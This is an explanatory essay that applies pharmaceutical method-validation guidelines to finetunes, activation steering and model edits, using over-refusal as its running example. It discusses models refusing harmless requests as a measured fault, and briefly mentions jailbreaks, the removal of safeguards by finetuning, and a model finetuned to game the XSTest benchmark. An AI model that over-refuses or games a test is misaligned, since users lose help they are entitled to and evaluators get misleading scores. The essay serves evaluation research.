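# What formal validation of a model behavior intervention should require

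## What is being validated: finetunes, steering and edits

A behavior intervention is a change made to an AI model to alter one of its behaviors. Developers make such changes to language models, the programs behind chatbots, to correct an outdated fact, reduce invented answers or adjust which requests a model refuses. Some of these changes concern safety, and a developer who relies on one needs good reason to believe that it changed the intended behavior and little else.

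Pharmaceutical companies face a comparable demand. To sell a medicine, a company must show regulators that its methods for measuring the drug's purity and strength are fit for that use, and guidelines dating back to the 1990s describe how. Researchers who study behavior interventions have mostly tested only whether the change works. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) reviewed twelve earlier methods and benchmarks for one kind of intervention and found only two that had examined, even in part, effects on closely related behaviors. None had tested whether those related behaviors survived an attack.

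Their main case, over-refusal, will serve as a running example. A model trained to refuse harmful requests often also refuses harmless ones that resemble them, such as a question about making a realistic prop knife for a play. Suppose a developer wants to reduce this. The target behavior, which the developer means to change, is the refusal of harmless requests. The protected behavior, which has to stay as it was, is the refusal of harmful requests, such as one for bomb-making instructions. Any other change is a side effect. Losing the protected behavior would be the worst side effect, but clumsier prose or weaker arithmetic would also count.

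Over-refusal and correct refusal are hard to change separately. In models that take spoken input, *AOR-Bench* (2026) found that an intervention against over-refusal could also reduce correct refusals. *PatchBench* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which pushing a model towards refusal damages its answers to harmless requests.

### Three ways to change a model

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time by passing numbers through a stack of layers. The weights are the model's stored numbers, set during training and fixed during use. The activations are the temporary numbers that each layer computes from the text being processed.

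Finetuning is further training that changes the model's weights. To reduce over-refusal, for example, a developer pairs each harmless request that the model wrongly refuses with a helpful reply. A careful developer also pairs harmful requests with refusals. For each example, the training program measures how improbable the desired reply is under the model, calculates a small change to each weight that would make that reply more probable, and applies those changes. It repeats this over many examples. In a variant, the model generates its own replies, a scoring rule or a second model rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. In both versions, the changed weights also affect replies to requests unlike any training example, which is how side effects arise.

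Activation steering leaves the weights alone and changes the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αw

Here h is the activation at one chosen layer and token position, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The steering vector w is a list of the same length that represents a direction, in this case from refusing towards complying. The steering strength α is a single number that multiplies w. The sum, h′ = h + αw, replaces h, and the later layers compute from it. Removing the addition restores the original model exactly.

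The simplest way to obtain w is to subtract one average activation from another. *AlphaSteer* (2025), which steers towards refusal, averages the last-token activations of prompts that the model refuses, does the same for prompts that it answers, and takes the difference. Goyal and Daumé steer away from over-refusal, using harmless requests with helpful replies as positive examples and harmless but alarming-looking requests with refusals as negative examples. They needed only 256 training examples. They also tried adding harmful requests with refusals to the positive examples, so that the vector would carry some information about which refusals to preserve. One method in their comparison computes a second direction for genuine refusal, removes from the first direction whatever the two share, and then removes what is left of the first direction from the activations instead of adding a vector.

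Model editing changes only a small block of the model's weights, usually to alter a single fact. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains the common method with a model that places Watts Humphrey at the Illinois Institute of Technology. The editor wants the model to answer "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" instead. The editor first finds the layer and token that most strongly determine the answer. The token is often the last one in the person's name. The block of weights at that point is W, the activation that enters it is k, and the output that would lead to the new answer is m. The editor then calculates a correction Δ and replaces W with W + Δ.

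The editor chooses Δ with two aims: (W + Δ)k should be close to m for the fact being edited, and Δk should be close to zero for a large sample of other facts, so that the correction doesn't change them. A number λ sets the weight of the second aim relative to the first. The problem has a direct algebraic solution, so the editor avoids the long optimization that a finetune would need to protect so many facts. The protected behavior here is the rest of the model's knowledge, especially the facts nearest the edit. For example, if a colleague called Mike also works at the Illinois Institute, the edit should not change that fact.

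### The evaluation needs validating too

To find out whether any of these changes worked, a developer sends the model a set of test requests before and after the change and scores the replies. The requests need to be chosen carefully. XSTest, a test set for over-refusal, pairs safe requests with unsafe ones of matching structure, so that developers can detect refusals triggered only by alarming wording.

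Scoring the replies is harder. The simplest method searches each reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". The main alternative is a judge model, a second language model that reads the reply and assigns it to a category. Both methods make mistakes, so the developer has to validate that the evaluation measures the behavior correctly as well as that the intervention changes the behavior as intended. An error in the evaluation can make a failed intervention appear to pass.

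*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) gives a sense of how large the error can be. It compared a search for 31 stock phrases with the consensus of two people who labeled 200 replies from 32 models as refusals or compliance. The search missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly because the models had declined in indirect language. Suppose that an unmodified model refuses 40 of 100 harmless requests and always uses stock phrases, so the search finds all 40. After steering, the model refuses the same 40 requests, but often indirectly. If the search catches these refusals at the rate it did in the study, it will count about 23, and the developer will report that over-refusal has fallen by more than two fifths, even though users are refused as often as before.

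The same scorer can hide damage to the protected behavior. Some replies open with a warning or an apology and then supply what the user asked for. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) calls this safety-prefaced compliance. A phrase search finds the apology and records a refusal. An intervention could therefore pass both tests even if it made the model evasive about prop knives and apologetic while explaining bombs.

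A scorer's errors cancel out in a before-and-after comparison only if the scorer errs equally often on both versions of the model, and an intervention may well change the style of reply that causes those errors. Error rates can differ widely between models, as *The Alignment Veto* (2025) found when it used a small judge model to detect refusals in a study of how safety training suppresses cultural knowledge. After checking a sample against human annotators, the paper concluded that 36.5% of the replies labeled as refusals were probably not refusals. Many gave an answer but hedged at length. The overall finding held after correction, but the errors were spread very unevenly across models, and for one model the apparent effect of safety training fell from 20.5% to 1.9%.

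In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, OpenAI's GPT-4o was a better judge than the phrase search, matching the human consensus on 94% of replies against 77.5%. The direction of a judge's errors also matters. *SARSteer* (2025), a steering study, compared its judge with human labels on 500 replies. The judge had marked 43 safe replies as unsafe and only 3 unsafe ones as safe. All 43 were clear refusals followed by harmless related material, such as advice on prevention. A judge like that will sometimes fail a good intervention, but for a safety decision that is less harmful than passing a bad one.

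*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* used two judges from different model families to reduce the risk that both had inherited the same bias. This is sensible, but it cannot establish that either judge is right. The FDA addressed the same problem for diagnostic tests in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), which recommends comparing a new test with a reference standard, the best available way of establishing whether a condition is present. Where none exists, it recommends that the manufacturer report only how far the new test agrees with another test, because two tests can agree and both be wrong. For refusals, the nearest thing to a reference standard is careful human labeling, but the two annotators in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* disagreed on nearly one reply in ten.

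Evaluations of edits also have weaknesses. One common check tests whether the edited model still gives "Illinois Institute of Technology" a higher probability than "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" when the question is about Mike. Liu and colleagues point out that this detects only a shift towards one particular wrong answer, so it could miss a shift towards a different one. Another check requires the exact wording of a reference answer. Liu and colleagues tried it on an unedited model, using 2,000 questions from a standard set. The model's answers agreed in substance with the reference for only about a third of the questions, and within that third it reproduced the exact wording about 0.5% of the time. This score is so close to zero before any edit that it can hardly fall further if an edit damages the model. They propose instead comparing the model's output probabilities before and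 after the edit, which requires no reference answer.

### What laboratories mean by validation

Validation has a settled meaning in chemistry. IUPAC is the international body that standardizes chemical terms, and its entry for *validation* defines it as confirmation by objective evidence that a method meets the requirements for a specific intended use. JCGM's vocabulary entry on *validation*, which covers measurement science in general, gives the example of a procedure that measures nitrogen in water. A laboratory may also validate the procedure for human serum, but that is a further validation. NIST's lexicon entry *Validation* lists the same definition and example under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories.

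The nitrogen example also applies to scorers. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) defends using phrase matching to count over-refusals on XSTest, where earlier researchers had checked it against human labels. It reports that a judge model built to detect harmful content usually undercounted the over-refusals of finetuned models by comparison. It also says that phrase matching works poorly on base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, because they do not reliably refuse in stock phrases. The paper's case for phrase matching therefore covers only certain prompts and models, and a developer who uses the scorer on others has to justify it again.

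Validation also involves setting the criteria before the experiments. ICH's *Validation of Analytical Procedures* (2023), a guideline shared by medicines regulators in many countries, says the laboratory should write a protocol before the study begins, stating the method's purpose, the characteristics under test and the criterion for each. A report of the results follows. The planning supplement in Eurachem's *Guides*, which serve analytical laboratories in Europe, likewise calls for target values and a way of judging fitness before any experimental work.

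A benchmark gain meets neither condition. It shows that a score rose on some set of questions, but not for what use the rise is large enough or what result would have counted as failure. Goyal and Daumé, for example, tried five values of the steering strength α from 0.5 to 4 and kept the one with the largest gap between compliance on harmless requests and compliance on harmful ones. That is a reasonable way to set up a comparison of methods, which was their purpose, but it would be dangerous as a test of fitness. A strength that raised harmless compliance by 30 points and harmful compliance by 10 would widen the gap by 20, so it would be chosen over one that raised harmless compliance by 15 and left harmful compliance unchanged. An acceptance criterion fixed in advance, such as a limit of one point on any rise in harmful compliance, would rule out the first strength however large its gap.

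### Specificity and robustness

Anyone who carries laboratory requirements over to AI models soon meets two words that change meaning on the way.

| Word | Field | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Laboratory methods (ICH) | The method measures the intended substance without interference from anything else in the sample |
| Specificity | Diagnostic tests (FDA) | The share of people without a condition whom the test reports as negative |
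| Specificity | Model editing (Liu and colleagues) | The edit changes the target knowledge and preserves the rest |
| Robustness | Laboratory methods (ICH) | The method stays reliable when the analyst deliberately varies its settings |
| Robustness | AI safety (Goyal and Daumé) | A behavior holds when inputs shift, above all when someone is trying to break it |

A single steering study can involve two of the meanings of specificity. The judge in *SARSteer* correctly passed 271 of 314 safe replies, so its specificity in the diagnostic sense was about 86%. That figure does not measure whether the steering was specific in the other sense, that is, whether it changed only the target behavior.

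Chemists disagree about the term as well. *Selectivity in analytical chemistry* (Vessman, Stefan and colleagues, 2001), written for IUPAC, discouraged "specificity" because the term is absolute and few if any methods are fully specific. It preferred "selectivity", which comes in degrees. ICH keeps both words and treats specificity as the ideal end of the scale. Model editors treat specificity as a matter of degree, but they do not all measure the same thing. *MetaKE* (2026) uses the usual definition, the share of unrelated prompts whose answers stay the same. *MuEdit* (2026) uses "specificity" for the success of the edit itself and calls the absence of side effects "locality". A specificity of 99% in *MuEdit* therefore means that nearly all the edits succeeded, and does not show how many unrelated answers changed.

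Goyal and Daumé divide specificity into three parts. General specificity means that the model keeps its fluency and unrelated abilities, control specificity means that it keeps the protected behavior on ordinary requests, and robust specificity means that it keeps the protected behavior under attack, for instance when a user puts a jailbreak (text designed to defeat the model's safeguards) before a harmful request. A chemist would probably take "robust specificity" to mean that a method can still tell two substances apart when the temperature of the equipment drifts. For a steering vector, this kind of robustness would mean that the result barely changes when α goes from 2.0 to 2.1 or when someone rewords the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. Adversarial robustness is a plainer name for resistance to attack, and a steered model can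 have either kind of robustness without the other.

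## What laboratory guidelines require

ICH adopted the current version of its validation guideline, known as Q2(R2), in November 2023. A companion guideline, *Analytical Procedure Development* (2023), known as Q14, covers the work that comes before validation. Both apply to the tests a company runs to decide whether a batch of medicine can go on sale and to measure how well it keeps in storage. A company may depart from Q2(R2) if it can justify doing so scientifically.

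An analyst checking whether a tablet contains the labeled 100 mg of a drug might use liquid chromatography. The analyst dissolves the tablet, pumps the solution through a packed column that different substances cross at different speeds, and records a signal as each one emerges. The size of the drug's peak in the recording gives the amount. Chemists call the substance being measured the analyte, and a measurement of the main ingredient an assay. The company that makes the tablet will also test for impurities, which may be left over from manufacture or form as the drug breaks down.

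The experiments that ICH normally expects depend on the question the test has to answer.

| Question | Specificity | Range | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this the right substance? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Is an impurity below its limit? | Yes | Detection limit only | No | No |
| How much of an impurity is there? | Yes | Response and quantitation limit | Yes | Yes |
| How much of the drug is there? | Yes | Response | Yes | Yes |

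Response here means the relation between the amount of analyte and the signal. Specificity is the only characteristic that every kind of test needs.

### Specificity

For an identity test, ICH expects positive results from samples that contain the analyte and negative results from samples that do not. The company should then run the test on substances that closely resemble the analyte, which should also test negative. This experiment is the most demanding, because a test that can tell a drug from table salt may still confuse it with a molecule that differs by a few atoms. XSTest checks refusals in a similar way, using matched pairs of safe and unsafe requests.

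For an assay, the analyst usually spikes the product, which means adding known amounts of its likely impurities, and checks that the measured amount of drug stays the same. If the measured amount in a tablet rises from 100 mg to 102 mg after the analyst adds 2 mg of a breakdown product, the method is probably measuring the breakdown product as drug. In chromatography, the analyst can focus on the two substances that emerge closest together, since they are the hardest to separate.

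If the company has no stock of the impurities, it can often create them by deliberately damaging the product. FDA's *Q2(R1) Validation of Analytical Procedures* (2005), the American edition of the previous ICH text, lists light, heat, humidity, acids and bases, and oxidation as ways to do this. Samples containing breakdown products are essential if the company will use the method to monitor a medicine in storage, because the method must then detect the drug's decay.

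If the company cannot obtain or isolate the impurities, it can compare its results with those of a second, well-understood method, called an orthogonal method. Ideally, the second method works on a different principle, so it is unlikely to confuse the same substances.

Some useful methods are not specific. In a titration, the analyst adds a reagent until the reaction is complete and calculates the amount of drug from the volume used, so anything else in the sample that reacts with the reagent inflates the result. ICH accepts a titration as the assay if the company pairs it with a suitable test for impurities. The FDA text of 2005 says that other procedures "could" compensate for a lack of specificity, and the 2023 version is stricter, saying that they "should" unless the company can justify an exception. Under this rule, a developer could keep using a phrase search that counts an apology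 followed by full instructions as a refusal, but only alongside a second scorer that catches such replies.

ICH also accepts a technical argument in place of an experiment in a few cases. For example, the company can predict from a mass spectrometer's resolution whether it will separate isotopes by their mass.

### Range, accuracy and precision

The range is the interval between the lowest and highest results for which the method performs acceptably. For an assay, ICH gives 80% to 120% of the declared content as a typical range, or 80 to 120 mg for the tablet. To show that the signal rises in proportion to the amount, the company should test at least five concentrations spread across the range, fit a straight line and report its slope, its intercept and a correlation coefficient. Tests that use antibodies or living cells often give an S-shaped curve, which is acceptable if the company finds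 a function that describes it.

Accuracy is how close a result is to the accepted true value. The company can measure a reference material of known purity, add known amounts of the drug to a mixture of the tablet's other ingredients and measure how much the method recovers, or compare results with those from a method that works on a different principle and whose accuracy the company also reports. A typical study tests three concentrations with three replicates each. For the tablet, the analyst might prepare three mixtures at each of 80, 100 and 120 mg of the drug and take all nine through the full procedure. If the results for the 100 mg mixtures average 98.5 mg, the recovery is 98.5%.

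The company has to report a confidence interval along with the average, and ICH expects the interval to be compatible with the acceptance criterion. Suppose the criterion is a recovery between 98% and 102%, and the interval runs from 97.2% to 99.8%. The average of 98.5% passes, but the true recovery could be below 98%, so the company would need to explain the result or collect more data.

The US Pharmacopeia (USP) publishes quality standards for medicines in the United States. An older edition of its *1225 Validation of Compendial Procedures* covers how to show that measured amounts rise one for one with true amounts. It requires the protocol to define how close to one the slope must be, and it rejects the absence of a statistically significant difference as a criterion. A small or noisy study will often find no significant difference even when the real difference is large.

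The same mistake is easy to make with a protected behavior. Suppose a developer sends 50 harmful requests to a model before and after steering, and the model refuses all of them both times. No significance test will find a difference. Yet a steered model that complies with 6% of such requests would still refuse all 50 about one time in twenty. If the acceptance criterion were a rise of at most one percentage point, the developer would need several hundred requests.

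Precision is the agreement between repeated measurements, and ICH divides it into three levels:

- *Repeatability* is agreement under the same conditions over a short time. The minimum is nine determinations across the range, such as three concentrations with three replicates, or six at 100% of the test concentration.
- *Intermediate precision* is agreement within one laboratory when the day, the analyst, the equipment or the environment changes. The company need not study these effects one at a time.
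- *Reproducibility* is agreement between laboratories, which takes a trial at several of them. Regulators usually don't require one for a drug application. It becomes relevant when a method is to be a published standard, or when several sites will use it.

A company can therefore get approval for a method that no outside laboratory has tried. A developer who cited pharmaceutical practice to justify demanding independent replication of every intervention would exceed what the guideline requires.

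### Detection and quantitation limits

Impurity tests have to work at very low concentrations. The detection limit is the smallest amount that the method can detect, and the quantitation limit is the smallest that it can measure with acceptable accuracy and precision. ICH gives a formula for each:

detection limit = 3.3σ / S

quantitation limit = 10σ / S

Here σ is the standard deviation of the signal, which the analyst can estimate by repeatedly measuring blanks, samples that contain none of the impurity. S is the slope of the calibration line, or how much the signal rises for each unit of concentration. If the blanks vary with a standard deviation of 10 units and the signal rises by 500 units for each microgram per milliliter, the detection limit is 3.3 × 10 / 500 = 0.066 micrograms per milliliter, and the quantitation limit is 10 × 10 / 500 = 0.2 micrograms per milliliter.

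The quantitation limit must be no higher than the level at which the company has to report the impurity. If that level were 0.1 micrograms per milliliter, this method could detect the impurity there but not measure it well enough. The formulas give only estimates, so the company should normally confirm the quantitation limit by measuring samples at or near it.

These limits also depend on the equipment. CDER's *Validation of Chromatographic Methods* (1994), a guide for the FDA staff who review drug applications, gives an example in which the quantitation limit for one compound was 0.21% on one commercial detector and 0.07% on another. An ageing lamp or column may have contributed to the difference. CDER therefore recommended including a standard at the quantitation limit in the method, so that the analyst can check each time whether the equipment can still measure that amount reliably.

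### Robustness comes earlier

Robustness has no column in the table because companies normally test it before validation begins. To test it for liquid chromatography, a company might vary the column temperature, flow rate, solvent acidity and extraction time. Under ICH's development guideline, a company that has done this during development need not repeat the tests for validation. It either submits the data or keeps them available for regulators who ask.

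Cost is the main reason for testing early. Vander Heyden, Nijhuis and colleagues (2006), in *Guidance for Robustness/Ruggedness Tests in Method Validation*, point out that if a company discovers late that its method is fragile, it has to redevelop a method it has already paid to optimize and validate.

The definition of robustness has also changed. The FDA text of 2005 defines a robust method as one that can "remain unaffected by small, but deliberate variations in method parameters". The 2023 guidelines define it as one that meets its performance criteria during normal use, and deliberate variation is the way to test this. Under the newer definition, the result can change as long as the method still meets those criteria. If a warmer column moves the tablet's reading from 100.0 to 100.6 mg, the temperature has affected the method, but a company that needs accuracy within 2% can accept the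 change.

The results determine how tightly the company must control each parameter. It can fix a single value or propose a range within which the method works. Once regulators approve the range, the company can change the parameter within it without notifying them, though validation data must cover the part it intends to use routinely. ICH distinguishes ranges established by varying one parameter alone from combined ranges, established by varying several together. A column temperature and a solvent acidity may each be harmless at the edge of its own range but spoil the result in combination.

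Robustness tests also help the company design a system suitability test, which analysts perform whenever they use the method. They run one or more known materials, such as a mixture of the drug and its closest impurity, and confirm that the equipment separates them as it should. If this test fails, the results for the actual samples are invalid.

### Two meanings of "ruggedness"

Older laboratory texts often use "ruggedness" where ICH uses "robustness", but some mean a different experiment. LCGC Europe, a magazine for chromatographers, quotes the old US Pharmacopeia definition of ruggedness as "the degree of reproducibility of test results" under a variety of normal conditions, such as different laboratories, analysts, instruments, batches of reagent and days. To measure ruggedness in this sense, people follow the written method under their usual conditions, and a statistician calculates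 how much their results vary.

The other tradition comes from the statistician W. J. Youden and the manuals of AOAC, an association that standardizes analytical methods. Here a single laboratory deliberately makes small changes to the procedure to find out which ones alter the result. *Harmonized guidelines for single-laboratory validation of methods of analysis* (Thompson, Ellison and Wood, 2002), written for IUPAC, defines ruggedness this way and recommends Youden's design, which examines seven factors in eight runs. The current standard for such experiments, ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Conducting Ruggedness Tests* (2026), allows two settings for each factor and warns that one factor's effect may depend on another's setting.

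The two experiments can lead to different conclusions about the same method. If every laboratory keeps its column at 35°C, a study of ordinary scatter will not reveal that the method fails at 30°C. A Youden test that included temperature could reveal this failure, but it would not measure how much results vary from one analyst to the next.

Ruggedness tests like Youden's began as preparation for trials between laboratories, which are expensive. ASTM International's *Ruggedness Testing* explains that participants without ruggedness results may not know which variables affect the measurement. Ruggedness tests therefore used to come just before the trial. Vander Heyden and colleagues describe how the tests moved earlier, towards method development, as companies tried to avoid late failures.

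By the 1990s, the terms ruggedness, robustness and reproducibility were being confused. In 1994, CDER asked developers to ensure "ruggedness or robustness", and in its next sentence called for methods that other analysts could reproduce on other equipment, on other days and at other sites. A column in LCGC North America observed that many people took all three terms to mean the same thing. In ICH's terminology, robustness covers deliberate changes to parameters, intermediate precision covers variation within a laboratory, and reproducibility covers variation between laboratories. The glossary of ICH's validation guideline has no entry for ruggedness.

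The US Pharmacopeia (USP) has proposed revising its chapter on validation, 〈1225〉, which has been in its present form since August 2017. In a briefing on the proposed revision of *〈1225〉 Validation of Compendial Procedures*, the responsible committee says it wants to align the chapter closely with ICH's 2023 text. *Proposed Revision of USP &lt;1225&gt; Published in the Pharmacopeial Forum* gives the new outline, which has headings for specificity, range, precision and accuracy, but none for ruggedness or robustness. The comment period ended on 31 January 2026. In May, USP was still publishing the existing chapter under its old title.

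Evaluators should check which experiment supports a claim that a behavior intervention is rugged. If three teams apply the same steering vector in their usual way, they measure the scatter among their results. A test closer to Youden's is for one team to deliberately change the steering strength, the system prompt and the wording of the requests.

### Protocol, transfer and revalidation

A company's pre-study protocol may draw on earlier data, including development data, if the company justifies their use. The number of replicates should normally reflect routine practice. If the company will routinely report the average of two measurements, a study based on averages of six would make the method look more precise than it will be.

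ICH has an extra rule for methods that calculate a result from many inputs through a statistical model, such as one that estimates a drug's concentration from a whole spectrum of light. The company builds the model on one set of samples and may tune it on an internal test set, but must validate it on independent samples. A developer who followed this rule would choose the steering strength on one set of requests and test whether the intervention meets the acceptance criteria on another. ICH notes that similar principles could apply to neural networks, but does not work out the details.

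When a method moves to a new laboratory, ICH expects some evidence that it still works there. The new laboratory can repeat some or all of the validation, or the company can have representative samples analyzed and compare the results. The company may also argue that no further experiment is necessary. Several laboratories can also validate the method together from the start, in which case USP's *〈1224〉 Transfer of Analytical Procedures* calls for an approved protocol with predetermined acceptance criteria.

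A company revalidates a method after a change to the method, the product or the manufacturing process, and the extent of revalidation depends on what the change could affect. In ICH's examples, a company that switches to a method based on a different principle validates the new method in full. If it modifies a method but keeps the same principle, it repeats only the tests for the affected characteristics.

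Changes to the product are easier to overlook because the method stays the same. But a new way of synthesizing the drug may leave a new impurity that the original specificity experiments didn't include. Similarly, after an update to the model beneath a steering vector, the developer may apply the same vector at the same strength, but the earlier tests of its effect were done on a different model.

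Routine monitoring continues between such changes. For methods that rely on a statistical model, ICH recommends comparing predictions with known values at regular intervals and after events such as equipment maintenance. Thompson and colleagues set a minimum of only one before-and-after comparison, on typical or control materials, for a new instrument, a new member of staff or a method that has been out of use.

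### Where other guidelines differ

Thompson and colleagues wrote for a wider range of laboratories than ICH did, including food-testing laboratories, and disagree with ICH on several technical points. They want at least six evenly spaced calibration standards, each measured at least twice, in random order. They reject the correlation coefficient as a test of linearity because it is misleading, and recommend checking for a curved pattern in the distances between the calibration points and the fitted line. ICH asks for the coefficient but also calls an analysis of those distances helpful.

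They are also more skeptical of detection and quantitation limits. A detection limit estimated from six blank measurements, their recommended minimum, can easily be wrong by a factor of two. They advise against using a quantitation limit in validation at all, since measurements below it still contain information. They prefer stating the uncertainty at each concentration and comparing it with what the user needs.

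A larger difference is whether other laboratories must test the method. In food testing, where legislation sometimes demands "fully validated" methods, full validation usually includes a trial at several laboratories. Thompson and colleagues treat validation in a single laboratory as a fallback when such a trial is impractical, or as preparation for one. They warn that a laboratory's own bias is usually the largest single source of uncertainty and that a laboratory working alone can easily miss it. Pharmaceutical companies can often skip the trial because they will use the method only in their own laboratories. An intervention that one developer publishes for others to use is more like a food-testing method, because it will be used outside the place where it was developed.

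ICH has a separate guideline, M10, for measuring drugs in blood and other biological samples. *AAPS Workshop Report on ICH M10* (Booth, Vazvaei and colleagues, 2019) discusses that year's draft, which set fixed limits of a kind that the general validation guideline leaves out. Calibration standards had to come within 15% of their true value, or 20% at the lowest concentration. In 80% of the batches of blood or other material tested, interference could not exceed 20% of the drug's signal at that lowest concentration. The laboratory had to use material from at least six sources to check whether differences between people's blood affected the result.

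Even with these numbers, workshop participants asked what a laboratory should do if one of the six sources failed. The draft set no pass mark for comparisons between two methods or two laboratories. These comparisons were meant to measure the difference so that researchers could interpret combined data correctly, and participants asked who would then decide whether to apply a correction.

### What the applicant has to decide

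The most consequential choice is which interfering substances to test. ICH leaves this to "scientific judgement with a consideration of interferences that could occur". Thompson and colleagues advise testing the likely worst cases when it is impractical to test everything, and explain how a chemist would identify them. For example, a color test for ammonia might be expected to react with certain amines, which are chemically similar. The specificity experiment therefore doesn't cover interference from substances the analyst didn't think of.

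A longer list also has drawbacks. The M10 draft required laboratories to check whether drugs that patients take together make each other less stable in stored samples. Participants at the workshop could not name a case of this happening, and a survey of 28 contract laboratories, covering 56 combinations, had found none. Booth and colleagues report a proposal to begin with a written argument and run experiments only if that was not enough.

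The applicant also chooses most of the acceptance criteria, the parameters for the robustness test and the design of the intermediate precision study. Pharmaceutical Technology's *Risk-Based Intermediate Precision Studies for Analytical Procedure Validation* (2019) criticized the lack of global guidance on designing intermediate precision studies. ICH has since added that the variations tested in these studies should ideally be based on a risk assessment and an understanding of the method, but it sets no general minimum number of days or analysts.

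According to Thompson and colleagues, the amount of validation a technique needs depends on how much experience laboratories have with it. Light checks for serious error are enough for a technique that laboratories have long used successfully. If they have little experience with it, the study must provide strong evidence for each assumption and will generally need to cover the full range of circumstances in detail. Activation steering needs this more thorough validation, given the gaps that Goyal and Daumé found in earlier evaluations.

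## Whether an intervention can be validated like a measurement

A company validates an assay to show that people can trust the number it produces. The assay measures how much drug a batch of tablets contains without changing the batch. A finetune or a steering vector changes the model, so it is more like the drug than the assay.

Interference in a measurement is error, which a chemist tries to minimize, but a treatment can be worthwhile despite its side effects. Doctors prescribe drugs that cause nausea when the benefit is large enough, and a developer might reasonably accept slightly clumsier prose in return for far fewer refusals of harmless requests. ICH's validation guideline provides no method for deciding whether such trade-offs are acceptable.

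However, every claim about an intervention depends on an evaluation, and an evaluation is a measurement. The model's replies are the samples, and the phrase search or judge model is the method. Most of the guideline applies to that method with little change. The method is specific if it doesn't count an apology followed by full instructions as a refusal, and precise if it gives the same result when the developer runs it again. For methods that sort samples into categories, ICH accepts a misclassification rate as a measure of accuracy, and researchers already calculate one when they compare a judge model with human labels.

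Some other requirements don't depend on chemistry. Researchers can write down acceptance criteria before an experiment and repeat the relevant tests after a change. In steering, the equivalent of a negative control (a sample that should give no result) is a vector that has the same length as the steering vector being tested but points in a random direction.

Validating the scorer doesn't show that the intervention is good. The scores may accurately show that harmful compliance has risen, or the damage may go undetected because nobody tested the behavior that changed. Laboratory guidelines therefore help mainly with the evaluation.

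### Accuracy without a true value

Even for the evaluation, one part of the guidelines is hard to apply. Maumy, Boulanger and colleagues (2008), in *Risk management for analytical methods*, express the purpose of a laboratory method as a condition:

P(|x − μ| < λ) ≥ β

Here x is a measurement, μ is the true value for that sample, λ is the largest acceptable error, and β is the required probability that the error stays within λ. For drugs in biological samples, λ is usually 15%, and they argue that β should be at least 80%.

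Suppose one method has no bias and its results scatter with a standard deviation of 10%. About 87% of its measurements will fall within the limit, so it passes. A second method reads 20% too high on average, with a standard deviation of only 2%, so fewer than 1% of its measurements will fall within the limit. A laboratory that didn't know the true value, μ, could still measure the scatter, and would probably choose the second method because its results agree closely with each other. A judge model that always counts an apology followed by instructions as a refusal has the same fault as the second method, because its verdicts on those responses are perfectly repeatable but wrong.

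No institute supplies certified samples of over-refusal. Most people would agree that a question about a prop knife is harmless, but they may disagree about a question on the dangerous dose of a common painkiller, which could come from a worried parent or someone at risk of self-harm.

Chemists also rely on agreement to some extent, because under ICH's definition of accuracy the true value can be a conventional one, meaning one that people have agreed to accept. A developer could create a reference in a similar way by writing a policy on what the model should refuse, having several qualified people label requests and replies under it, and settling their disagreements by a fixed procedure. The labels would be a reference for that policy only.

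Medical regulators already accept references of this kind. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which covers medical devices that contain AI, allows clinicians' judgments to serve as the reference standard. The manufacturer should then explain how many clinicians took part, their qualifications, what information they saw and how it combined their judgments. It should also consider how uncertain the reference is and whether the reference and the software tend to make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes are a particular danger when one language model supplies the reference labels and a similar one does the scoring. In *Eval Factsheets*, Bordes, Ross and colleagues (2025) warn that evaluation can become circular when a model generates the reference answers.

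FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August 2026, asks for views on how to assess devices that generate text. According to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares applications for such devices, the paper suggests two ways to assess answers to open-ended questions, which can have several good answers. They can be compared with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with what a median clinician would do.

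An agreed reference also limits the accuracy a developer can claim. For a method that relies on a statistical model, ICH expects the reference procedure to perform at least as well as the new method is supposed to. If two annotators disagree on nearly one reply in ten, as in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, a developer can't use one person's labels to show that a judge model is right 98% of the time.

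In some cases, ICH lets a company infer accuracy once it has established precision, specificity and response within the range. This shortcut would be risky for a judge model, because the developer can only show the model's specificity for the kinds of reply someone thought to test.

### Whether the test represents the behavior

Even with correct labels and a scorer that reproduces them, the score may be a poor measure of over-refusal if the test requests are unlike those users send. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Because there is no true value to check the score against, evidence of construct validity is the nearest substitute.

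*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), a RAND working paper, distinguishes two ways an evaluation can mislead. The result may be wrong even for the setting tested, or it may be correct for that setting but fail to carry over to real use. As examples of the first problem, the paper cites studies in which rewording or restructuring benchmark questions substantially changed the results, and another in which ten runs of the same science test gave noisy scores.

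The paper's example of the second problem is Meta's test of how often its Llama 3 model complied with requests for harmful content. The test didn't account for people removing the safeguards, which is cheap to do by finetuning. The paper concludes that the result was a poor proxy for the real risk. A developer who reduces over-refusal in a model that anyone can download has the same problem, because the refusal rate measured before release applies only to the unmodified model.

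Researchers have made limited progress on this. Bordes and colleagues at Meta wrote in December 2025 that construct validity remained underexamined. For example, two benchmarks may both claim to measure reasoning but test it in incompatible ways. Bordes and colleagues propose a 27-item questionnaire on which an evaluation's creators record what it measures, where the data came from, who or what judges the answers, and what threatens its validity. A completed questionnaire would make a weak evaluation easier to spot, but it wouldn't supply the missing evidence.

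FDA's discussion paper, as Innolitics describes it, names three problems with public benchmarks: the questions may have been in the models' training data, most models may already score near the top, and the questions may not represent real use. XSTest is public, so a developer could finetune a model on similar prompts until it scored almost perfectly, and the model might still refuse other harmless requests.

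The developer could check for this by drawing a random sample of real requests, having people identify the harmless ones, and seeing whether models that do better on XSTest refuse fewer of them. If the two rankings disagree, the XSTest score measures something narrower than over-refusal.

### Side effects without a list

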